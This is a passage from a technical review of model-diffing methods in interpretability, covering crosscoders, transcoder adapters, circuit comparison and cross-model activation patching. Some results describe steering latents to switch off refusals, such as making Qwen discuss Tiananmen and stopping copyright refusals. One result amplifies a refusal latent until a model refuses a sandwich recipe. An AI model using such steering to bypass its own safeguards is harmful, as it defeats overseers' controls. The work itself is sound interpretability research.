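| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 |

The paper lists five successes for the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents but gives the total as four. Some successes are clearer than others. Steering the original model with the cake latent made it agree that bakers recommend an oven at 450°F. For the word-guessing model, steering produced riddles and caution but never the secret word, "gold". The researchers found that word by reading the texts that activated the latent. Steering with the latent for the love of cats made the original model express fondness for animals in general.

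The researchers also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of one model, and every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easy to pass because the activation difference is zero on every token. A control pair trained with different seeds would have shown whether the method flags incidental changes as meaningful.

If the goal is only to identify the subject of narrow training, the Activation Difference Lens is a better place to start. It did about as well as *Delta-Crosscoder* on most of these tasks and better on the one involving a love of cats. It also needs about 50,000 tokens, while *Delta-Crosscoder* used 200 million. The crosscoder, however, can separate several changes. In the models trained on bad advice, it found one latent that controlled harmful answers and another that controlled refusals, which an average difference would have blended.

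### Learning the change in a layer's computation

All the methods so far compare activations, so they can show that the models differ at layer 20 without showing whether layer 20 is responsible. Training may have left that layer alone and changed only what reaches it. For an MLP, the difference in output splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_B(h^B) - \mathrm{MLP}_A(h^A) = \big[\mathrm{MLP}_B(h^B) - \mathrm{MLP}_A(h^B)\big] + \big[\mathrm{MLP}_A(h^B) - \mathrm{MLP}_A(h^A)\big]$$

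The first bracket is the change in what the MLP does with a given input, and the second comes from the change in its input. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* isolates the first. It puts the reference model's MLPs into the changed model and trains a small sparse network, the adapter, beside each one to supply the missing part of its output. Every latent in an adapter describes part of a change in computation, so researchers don't need to sort shared latents from exclusive ones.

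The main experiment compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained to reason at length before answering. With the old MLPs and no adapters, the changed model's most likely next token differed 28.5% of the time. Adapters with an average of 0.1 active latents per token reduced this to 13.6%, and denser ones to 9.2%. Directly retraining the MLPs on similar data gave 8.5%, so the adapters achieved most of the reduction that retraining did.

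A language model sorted the latents by what activated them. About 48% concerned general language, 37% mathematics, science or code, and only 9% habits typical of reasoning models, such as doubting an earlier step. Some of the 85% in the two larger groups may reflect superficial changes, since an MLP that writes its old output in a slightly rotated direction also needs adapter latents. But removing them affected the model's accuracy.

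The researchers then traced the model's habit of writing "Wait" and reconsidering. They identified 5,623 latents, 2.5% of the total, that either promote hesitation words or activate on the chat template. Removing them reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest. The researchers also started without any adapter latents and added groups back. Adding only the template latents gave a rate of 0.2 and adding only the hesitation latents gave 1.5, but adding both restored the full 5.5, so testing either group alone would have missed most of the effect.

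The adapters cover only MLPs, so the method leaves any change in attention unexplained. It would be a poor choice for studying training that mainly affects how information moves between tokens.

### Models with different architectures

Most of these methods need the two models to share a coordinate system, which a fine-tuned model inherits from its reference. Models trained separately don't share one. For example, an activation has 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B and 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Even when the widths match, the difference is meaningless because the coordinates don't correspond.

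A crosscoder still works, because it learns a separate direction for each model. It only needs pairs of activations from the same point in the same text, but these are harder to get when the models use different tokenizers. Jiralerspong and Bricken solve this by comparing the text behind the tokens. For example, one tokenizer might keep "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". The algorithm compares "1989" with "198", finds that they differ, and adds the next token, "9", to the shorter side. Both sides now match, so it pairs the activations at the last token of each. In a test on 1,000 texts with Llama and Qwen, the algorithm fully aligned 99.2% of them. The failures mostly involved unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks and box-drawing symbols.

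Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder also reserves part of the dictionary for each model. In the main version, 5% of its 131,072 latents (about 6,550) belong only to one model, 5% belong only to the other, and the rest are shared. An exclusive latent can neither read from nor reconstruct the other model's activations, so its decoder norm for that model is zero. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on the same pair, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

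The crosscoder will have about 6,550 exclusive latents per model however similar the models are, so a latent's place in the reserved part is no longer evidence of a difference. On artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added an independent check. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered both models. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The reserved latents received the top score of 5 more often than the most exclusive latents of an ordinary crosscoder. A high score may also mean that the map translated the direction badly, so it is only supporting evidence that a latent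 is exclusive to one model.

### What separates Qwen from Llama

The main test compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations. The latents reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the status of Taiwan, the status of Hong Kong and criticism of China's foreign lending. Those reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism.

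| Latent | Amplified | Suppressed | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | Strongly pro-government answers | Qwen discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Strong assertions of American superiority | No notable effect | 4 of 5 |

Across 30 prompts, steering changed the ratings for each ideology in the model that had the latent but barely changed them in the other. When the researchers steered on questions about other countries, the answers still turned to China or the United States, so the latents don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

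Suppressing the Llama latent may have done nothing because Llama's ordinary answers were already balanced, which left little to remove.

Three of the five runs reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random seed. The other two reserved 1% and 3%. The American exceptionalism latent appeared in two of the three 5% runs. The narrower Qwen latents appeared in two or three of the five runs, so failing to find such a latent in one run is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

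Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political latents. They made a more convincing discovery when they compared GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and found a latent they hadn't known to look for, one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, although the model then mostly invented the text. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also found a Communist Party latent in the DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3 8B, so this isn't an independent confirmation.

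These results don't show where a feature came from, or that the other model lacks the concept. Llama could represent the views of the Chinese Communist Party without a direction that matches Qwen's. Most of the reserved latents had no clear link to behaviour. Anthropic notes that a single comparison can produce thousands of candidates, and presents the method as a way to screen for possible differences before testing them.

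### Choosing a method

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* estimates the compute needed to train dictionaries at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 8,000 latents per layer and 380 million tokens. SAEs on one model take about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, crosscoders 1.9 × 10¹⁹ and adapters 4.8 × 10¹⁹. By the same formula, SAEs on differences would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹. At a single layer, running the two models takes nearly all the compute, so an SAE on differences needs almost as much as a crosscoder.

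For comparing a fine-tuned model with its reference, a fixed SAE is worth trying first if one already exists. If it finds nothing, or the change is broad, an SAE trained on differences is the most promising next step. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder is best kept for unrelated models, because in preliminary tests on fine-tuned models it tended to produce pairs of matching latents, one exclusive to each model.

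| Method | Access needed | Computing cost | Breadth of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed SAE | Both models and an SAE for the reference model | Very low if the SAE exists, plus steering tests | Narrow, with a known behaviour to test |
| SAE retrained in stages | Both models, the original SAE and the fine-tuning data | Four further rounds of SAE training | Narrow |
| SAE on differences | Both models, with the same architecture | Running both models and training one SAE | Broad, such as chat training; one success on a narrow backdoor |
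| Delta-Crosscoder | Both models, with the same architecture; fine-tuning data optional | A crosscoder plus 200,000 generated answers | Narrow |
| Transcoder adapters | Both models' weights, with the same architecture | About 2.5 times a crosscoder at every layer | Broad, if the change is mainly in the MLPs |
| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Activations from any two models | A crosscoder plus descriptions of thousands of latents | Very broad, such as between unrelated models |

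## Comparing circuits between models

A learned dictionary can show which features changed between two models, but not how each model's components work together to produce an answer. To study that, researchers find the circuit for one task in each model and compare the two circuits. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a circuit in each model, using the same method, prompts and circuit size.
2. Check that each circuit is faithful to its own model.
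3. Measure how much the two circuits overlap.
4. Run each model with only the connections in the other model's circuit, and see how much of the task performance remains.

The last step is called a transfer test. Only the list of connections moves between the models, and each model still computes its own activations.

### Edge attribution patching

Circuit searches treat a model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. The direct way to test an edge is to patch it with the value from a corrupted prompt, but this takes a separate run for every edge. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and about a million in larger models.

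Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$\big(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_v}$$

where $a_u(x)$ is $u$'s output on the clean prompt, $a_u(x')$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $m$ is the outcome measure, such as a logit difference. The gradient $\partial m / \partial\, \mathrm{in}_v$ is the rate at which $m$ changes with the input to $v$. If corrupting the prompt changes $u$'s output by 0.5, and $m$ rises by 2 for each unit of input to $v$, the estimated effect is 1.

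The estimate fails when the gradient at the clean prompt is misleading. Suppose $m$ equals an activation up to a value of 1 and stays at 1 above that. The activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching lowers $m$ from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the score is zero too.

A variant called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points, usually five, between the corrupted and clean inputs. If the activation moves evenly between its two values, the points are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradient is 1 at three of them and 0 at the other two, so the average gradient is 0.6 and the score is −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, close to the true effect of −1. Researchers then average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest scores, often the top 5%.

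### Faithfulness in each model

Let $m(N)$ be the full model's average result on the task, $m(\varnothing)$ the result with every edge patched, and $m(C)$ the result with only the edges outside circuit $C$ patched. A common definition of faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's result, and 0 means it does no better than patching everything. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that work against the answer, such as those from the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small.

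The score becomes unstable when $m(N)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ are close, because the denominator is nearly zero. In one of Rai and colleagues' tests, a circuit scored 2.49, and resampling the prompts could move the scores on that test by about 122 percentage points. They excluded the comparison. The same problem can easily arise when comparing models, because the reference model may barely be able to do the task.

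Some studies define faithfulness differently. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, use

$$1 - \frac{|F(M) - F(C)|}{F(M)}$$

where $F(M)$ is the full model's performance and $F(C)$ the circuit's. This formula has no empty-circuit baseline. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 3 and the circuit 3.2, faithfulness is 80% by this formula but only 20% by the first one. An 80% from one study therefore can't be compared with an 80% from another without checking the formula.

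A faithful circuit may also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another for entity binding, the task of remembering which object is in which box. Neither circuit worked on the other task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. They then searched for a single circuit using an equal mix of prompts from both tasks. At the same size as the separate circuits, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and 98% of its edges were also in at least one of them.

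If fine-tuning changes how a model handles only some of the prompts, finding a single circuit per model could obscure that change. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts with similar attribution scores before searching for circuits. This cleanly separated prompts from different tasks, but within a task it was clearly better than random grouping only where the mechanisms seemed to differ most.

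### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Some studies instead report the shared fraction $s$, the share of one circuit's edges that are also in the other. If both circuits have $n$ edges, they have $sn$ edges in common and $2n - sn$ edges in total, so

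$$J = \frac{s}{2 - s}$$

A shared fraction of 0.65 thus gives a Jaccard similarity $J$ of 0.65 / 1.35, or 0.48. Both numbers describe the same pair of circuits, but "two-thirds shared" makes them sound much more similar than "a Jaccard similarity below a half" does.

The formula also gives the overlap expected by chance. If two circuits each contain a random 5% of the edges, about 5% of one will also be in the other, so $J$ is about 0.05 / 1.95, or 0.026. The chance level rises with circuit size, to 0.05 for circuits with 10% of the edges and 0.33 for circuits with half of them.

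The overlap also depends heavily on the search method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used EAP-IG and relevance patching, which calculates the gradient differently, to find circuits for six tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model had an average $J$ of only 0.23, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average of 0.56. If researchers used one method on the reference model and another on the changed model, the difference between the methods could be larger than any effect of training.

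### Circuits during fine-tuning

In February 2025, Wang and colleagues tracked circuits during fine-tuning on five kinds of mathematics problems, including arithmetic, number sequences and least common multiples. They chose problems that the models initially did badly on. Earlier studies had mostly used tasks that the reference model could already do, which may be why they found that fine-tuning mainly strengthened existing mechanisms.

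In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and searched for circuits with 5% of the model's edges at each checkpoint. By their formula, faithfulness was above 80% on most tasks throughout, even before fine-tuning, when accuracy was low. Faithfulness can be high when accuracy is low because it measures the circuit's agreement with the full model, whether or not the model is right. The circuit found before fine-tuning may therefore partly describe how the model reaches wrong answers.

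The circuits changed less between checkpoints as training went on. In the three tasks Wang and colleagues highlight, the edges changed two to three times as much as the nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed very little. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly rearranges the connections between components.

Some of the gap between edges and nodes may come from how the circuits are built. A node stays in a circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If training replaces nine of a head's ten edges in the circuit, the edge list changes a lot while the node list stays the same.

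Their measure of change can't be converted to a Jaccard similarity either. At each step between checkpoints, they count the edges that entered or left the circuit, then average these counts and divide by the size of the initial circuit. Suppose ten edges of a 100-edge circuit are replaced at each of ten steps, which makes 20 changes per step, or a change rate of 20%. The $J$ between the first and final circuits is 1 if the same ten edges keep leaving and returning, since the two circuits are then identical, but 0 if ten different original edges leave each time and never return.

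Wang and colleagues also tested whether the edge changes could guide fine-tuning, by giving more of LoRA's added weights to the layers whose edges had changed most. Performance was 2.46% better on average than with standard LoRA using a similar number of weights. This suggests that edge changes can be used to find layers where training helps, but it doesn't show that those particular edges caused the improvement.

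### Base and instruction-tuned models

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, June 2026) includes both overlap and transfer tests. It is about anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Models answered 100 multiple-choice questions with numerical answers. Before each question, a sentence about a slot machine gave a low or high number. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the low anchor was 15 and the high one was 49. In the control prompts, a string of Xs replaced the number.

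Owusu and colleagues used EAP-IG on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their outcome measure was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the anchor. They scored each circuit's faithfulness as the share of the gap between the control and anchored prompts that it recovered.

When circuits contained 5% of edges, the base and instruction-tuned versions shared 64% to 66% of their circuit edges, a $J$ of 0.47 to 0.49. Within a single model, the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits had a $J$ of 0.49 to 0.55. Instruction tuning therefore changed which edges were in the circuit only slightly more than switching from a low anchor to a high one.

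The table shows the faithfulness of these circuits. In the last column, the circuit comes from the same model but from prompts with the opposite anchor.

| Model tested | Anchor | Its own circuit | Circuit from the other version | Circuit for the opposite anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | Low | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Qwen instruct | Low | 0.89 | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| Llama base | Low | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
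| Llama instruct | Low | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Qwen base | High | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Qwen instruct | High | 1.07 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Llama base | High | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama instruct | High | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so the two versions clearly have something in common. But transfer was unreliable, with faithfulness ranging from 0.17 to 1.86 across the eight tests even though the overlap between versions was nearly the same in all of them. The score of 1.86 is also a poor result, because a circuit that recovers 186% of the gap is far from reproducing the model's behaviour.

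The average distance from a perfect score of 1 was 0.18 for a model's own circuit, 0.29 for the opposite-anchor circuit and 0.46 for the other version's circuit. This gives limited support to Owusu and colleagues' conclusion that instruction tuning changes which edges matter most. Nearly all of the extra error was on low-anchor prompts, and the instruction-tuned Qwen model's score fell from 1.07 to 0.46 without any change of model. Llama instruct's own low-anchor circuit scored only 0.41, so it was a poor standard for judging a transferred circuit.

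Transfer looked much better when the researchers summarized all circuit sizes in one number, the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. Circuits from the other version scored 0.90 to 0.99, about as high as the model's own circuits. But circuits with up to 5% of the edges account for only a twentieth of that area, and most circuits do well once they include half of the model. Even random circuits scored at least 0.25. To show whether a small circuit transfers, researchers should report the result at that size.

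### Overlap needs a noise floor

A circuit search on new prompts gives a somewhat different circuit even if the model hasn't changed. Rai and colleagues split the prompts for one version of a task into two halves, found a circuit from each, and measured a $J$ of 0.58 between the two circuits. Méloux and colleagues found a similar figure, 56%, with resampled datasets. So the highest overlap to expect between two models may be nearer 0.6 than 1.

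A $J$ of 0.58 corresponds to a shared fraction of 0.73, compared with 0.64 to 0.66 for the base and instruction-tuned models in the anchoring study. Much of the apparent change from instruction tuning could therefore be noise. Subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong, because the tasks and numbers of prompts differed. Owusu and colleagues also used the same questions for both models, which should reduce the noise, but they don't report a floor for their own data.

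A researcher can measure the floor by splitting the prompts into halves, finding a circuit from each half in both models, and measuring how much the two circuits within each model overlap. For a fair comparison between models, the reference model's circuit should come from the first half of the prompts and the changed model's circuit from the second half. If these two circuits overlap clearly less than the two within either model, training probably changed the circuit. Repeating the split many times would show how much the overlaps vary.

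The wording of the prompts also affects how much circuits overlap. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing only the difficulty, sentence structure or subject matter. For example, they replaced people's names with letters, or asked about the eighth box in a list instead of the first. They grouped the variants by task, model and type of change, so each group compared circuits within a single model. The average overlap in these groups ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. If a base model reads plain text and a chat model reads the same questions in a chat template, the difference in format alone could lower the overlap.

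Low overlap doesn't always mean that circuits work differently. Two of the comparisons had similar overlaps but opposite transfer results:

| Variants compared | $J$ | Own circuits | Swapped circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two or three numbers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.36 | 0.93 and 0.90 | 0.93 and 0.90 |
| Indirect objects with names or letters, GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.73 and 0.83 | 0.60 and 0.56 |

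The addition circuits for the two variants shared only about half of their edges, but each worked as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. The model may have several interchangeable routes, or the unshared edges may contribute little. In GPT-2 small, each circuit did worse on the other variant.

Transfer scores also need a noise floor. Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts to measure how much each circuit's faithfulness varied, and counted a transfer as failed only if it fell short by more than that amount. The typical floor was 5.6 percentage points, but some were above 20. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

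Many circuits transfer in only one direction, which is a good reason to test both. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. The circuit for the eighth box scored 1.22 on questions about the first, compared with 0.80 for the first box's own circuit. Rai and colleagues' rule counts the second result as a successful transfer because it penalizes only scores that are too low.

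### Components or neurons

Two circuits can look alike or different depending on the size of their parts. Li and Subramani built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and, separately, from individual neurons inside the MLPs. For each task, they kept the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

Component circuits for tasks as different as addition, logic and science questions had an average $J$ of 0.56. For neuron circuits, $J$ was 0.35 to 0.56 between the easy and hard versions of the same science test, and at most 0.19 for every other pair of tasks.

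The overlap between components is high partly because there are few to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a 10% circuit has about 24. For addition, an average of 23.7 of these were MLP blocks, out of only 26 in the model. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, so $J$ is at least 22/26, or 0.85, whatever the tasks are.

Li and Subramani also found that removing a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points. Many of the shared components therefore seem to be needed for almost any task. If a base model and its chat version share most of their components for addition, this may only mean that both still use their MLPs. Comparing the addition circuits with circuits for an unrelated task would show how much of the overlap is specific to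 addition.

Neurons have the opposite problem because they vary between examples. The neurons in a task's circuit made up about 4% of a typical example's own circuit, compared with 89% for components. Low neuron overlap between two models could therefore come from instability within each model. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) found that base and instruction-tuned models shared only 8.5% to 29% of their top 200 neurons across three tasks. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between two sets of prompts, and didn't measure faithfulness or the overlap between repeated searches in one model.

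Converting the published figures to $J$ makes it easier to see which ones are comparable.

| Comparison | Units | $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two random circuits | 5% of edges | 0.026 |
| Two halves of one dataset, one model (Rai and colleagues) | Top 5% of edges | 0.58 |
| Variants of one task, one model (Rai and colleagues) | Top 5% of edges | 0.30–0.66 on average |
| Low and high anchors, one model (Owusu and colleagues) | Top 5% of edges | 0.49–0.55 |
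| Base and instruction-tuned models (Owusu and colleagues) | Top 5% of edges | 0.47–0.49 |
| Different tasks, one model (Li and Subramani) | Components | 0.56 on average |
| Different tasks, one model (Li and Subramani) | Neurons | At most 0.19, apart from the two science tests |
| Base and instruction-tuned models (Herring and colleagues) | Top 200 neurons | 0.04–0.17 |

The first five rows use the same units and circuit size, and the four measured ones all use EAP-IG, so a rough comparison is reasonable. The other rows differ in too many ways to compare, so the gap between 0.48 for edges and 0.04 to 0.17 for neurons doesn't show that instruction tuning changes neurons more than connections.

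### Different components, same algorithm

Earlier work on training checkpoints found that the components in a circuit can change while the algorithm stays the same. For example, one head might copy the right name in the reference model, and a different head might copy it in the changed model. The overlap then falls and the transfer test may fail, even though both models solve the task the same way.

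Circuits for the same task can also become less consistent across examples during training. Li and Subramani searched for circuits at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. For each task, they identified the components that appeared in at least 95% of the examples' circuits. In the first 32 billion tokens of training, these shared components made up 44% to 67% of a typical example's circuit, depending on the task. From about 400 billion tokens until the final training stage, they made up 0% to 26%. A low overlap between an early and a late checkpoint could partly reflect this growing variation between examples, so researchers need to measure the noise floor at both checkpoints.

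To find out whether two models use the same algorithm, researchers have to test what the components do as well as which ones matter. Two circuits with exactly the same edges could still implement different algorithms, because an edge can matter equally in both models while carrying different information. For the task with Mary and John, researchers could look for heads that copy names in each model, wherever those heads are.

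## Swapping activations between models to test causes

Comparing activations, latents or circuits shows where two models differ, but any of these differences may be a by-product of training. For example, fine-tuning on recipes may make a latent for numbered lists more active, even if that latent contributes nothing to the model's cooking advice.

A researcher can test whether a difference in activations causes a difference in behaviour by running both models on the same text, copying the activation from one model into the other, and checking whether the behaviour transfers too. This is patching with a second model in place of a second prompt. Copying from the changed model into the reference model tests whether the activation is enough to produce the new behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the changed model needs its own activation to produce it.

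### The entity-tracking study

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They wanted to know why training Llama-7B on arithmetic had made it better at tracking which object is in which box. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, and the model had to name what was in one of them, so guessing would be right 14% of the time.

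They first found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some of these heads locate the correct object in the prompt. The last group, the Value Fetchers, attends to that position and copies the object. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model while mean-ablating the other heads.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, Llama's circuit only |
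|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Llama-7B's circuit still worked after fine-tuning. In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, it performed better than the full Llama-7B model, but it didn't account for all of their improvement. Those models' own circuits had 175 heads and included nearly all of the heads in Llama-7B's circuit.

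To find the step that had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Goat-7B and Llama-7B on the same prompts and copied the output of one group of heads at a time from Goat into Llama. The Value Fetchers' output alone raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. The output of the heads that pass on the object's position also raised it considerably. FLoat-7B gave similar results. The copying could have failed if fine-tuning had moved the information into directions that Llama's later layers couldn't use.

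The result shows that the improvement passes through the Value Fetchers, but training may have produced it elsewhere. The Value Fetchers act near the end of the computation, so their output in Goat depends on everything Goat did earlier. Even if training had improved only the heads that find the position, the Value Fetchers would have copied the right object more often, and patching them would still have given full recovery. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the extra heads and the shared ones both contributed. Separating the two contributions would require giving the Value Fetchers of both models the same input.

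### When a few components recover the change

*Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) works out when this kind of patch should succeed. If fine-tuning changed the computations of only a few components, copying all of their outputs into the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, because every unchanged component then receives the same input as in the fine-tuned model and gives the same output.

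Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so a small patch usually gives only an approximation. If $m$ is a measure of performance, $A$ is the reference model, $B$ is the changed model and $S$ is the set of patched components, the recovery is

$$\frac{m(A_{S \leftarrow B}) - m(A)}{m(B) - m(A)}$$

Recoveries for single components can't be added to get the recovery for a set. Suppose component $u$ affects the output only through component $v$. Patching either one alone may recover 100% of the change, but patching both would then also recover 100%, not 200%. Asiaee therefore uses single patches to rank the components and then measures the recovery from patching whole sets.

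He fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, separately on three kinds of questions. He measured performance by the log probability of the reference answer, including the token that ends it. He could patch 408 components of the model, each an attention head or an MLP block.

| Questions | Recovery, top 5 components | Recovery, top 16 components | Share of the improvement from the end token |
|---|---|---|---|
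| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| Biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 103% | 102% | 60–63% |

The 93% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the measured improvement on MMLU came from learning to stop after the answer. Accuracy stayed near chance (25%). On PubMedQA, the fine-tuned model answered "yes" to 99.7% of the test questions. A few components may be enough for changes this simple. The improvement in mathematics was spread over much longer answers and needed more components.

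A recovery of 103% is possible because the patched model can score slightly better than the model that supplied the activations. The patched model is a mixture of the two models, which Asiaee calls a chimera. A recovery near 100% therefore doesn't prove that the two models behave alike.

The study also gives direct evidence that large activation differences can be misleading. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, patching the five components with the best single-patch scores recovered 94% of the improvement on PubMedQA. Patching the five whose activations had changed most made the base model much worse, with a recovery of −71%. These results come from a single training run, but ranking components by the size of the change also did worse than ranking them by patching on all three tasks in the smaller model.

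Finding the right components doesn't show that training them would work best. Asiaee trained small LoRA adapters on the blocks containing the highest-ranked heads and compared them with adapters of equal size on random blocks. The adapters on the chosen blocks did slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on mathematics.

### The hybrid KL test

Minder and colleagues used a cross-model test to check whether the latents that a crosscoder marks as chat-specific affect the chat model's behaviour. At each token, they took the base model's activation at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and added a chosen set $S$ of latents:

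$$h_S = h^A + \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i^B$$

Here $A$ is the base model, $B$ is the chat model, $f_i$ is the latent's activation and $d_i^B$ is its direction in the chat model. They ran $h_S$ through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the resulting predictions $p_S$ with the chat model's own predictions $p_B$:

$$D_S = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_B), \qquad \text{gap closed} = 1 - \frac{D_S}{D_\varnothing}$$

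$D_\varnothing$ is the KL divergence with no latents added. The later layers still come from the chat model, so the test covers only differences already present at the middle layer and leaves out whatever chat training changed after it.

To test the whole dictionary, they replaced the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's and kept the base model's reconstruction error. They used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. All the latents together closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens of each response. These early tokens matter because the KL divergence there was more than three times as high as over full responses.

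Minder and colleagues then tested whether the latents that looked most specific to the chat model were the ones that mattered. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms into a top and a bottom half. On the early tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. The halves were the same size, so the number of latents added can't explain the difference.

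The same ranking failed in the L1 crosscoder, where the latents with the highest relative norms did about as well as the lowest ones, or worse. With latent scaling as the ranking instead, the top half of the L1 latents did nearly as well as the top half in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder had found useful latents, but its decoder norms didn't identify them.

They also tested what the crosscoder had missed by combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the chat model's reconstruction had, so the crosscoder again missed at least as much as it captured. On the early tokens, the error did more than twice as badly as the reconstruction, so the crosscoder seems to capture how a response begins better than how it continues.

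The mixture that uses the chat model's activations only at chat-template tokens had a KL divergence of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 on the early tokens. It did at least as well as the top BatchTopK half, so using the chat model's activations at a few template positions closed about half of the gap on early tokens. The rest of that gap must depend on activations at other tokens.

All these mixtures add something from the chat model to the base model's activations. They show how much of the chat model's behaviour those additions can produce, but not whether the chat model would lose that behaviour if the same components were removed from it.

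### Swapping a single direction

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests the opposite direction with a more precise swap. The researchers suspected that the average activation difference $\bar\delta$ between a narrowly fine-tuned model and its reference is a form of overfitting. If so, removing it should make predictions worse on the training documents and better on other text.

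To test this, they replaced the changed model's activation with the reference model's along $\bar\delta$ only, at every token:

$$\tilde h^B = P h^A + (I - P)\, h^B, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. If $\bar\delta$ pointed along the first coordinate, the swap would replace the first entry of $h^B$ with the first entry of $h^A$ and leave the others alone. With $u = \bar\delta / \lVert\bar\delta\rVert$, the same formula becomes

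$$\tilde h^B = h^B - \big[u \cdot (h^B - h^A)\big]\,u$$

The swap therefore removes only the difference between the models along that direction, whereas ablating the direction would also remove anything useful that both models store there.

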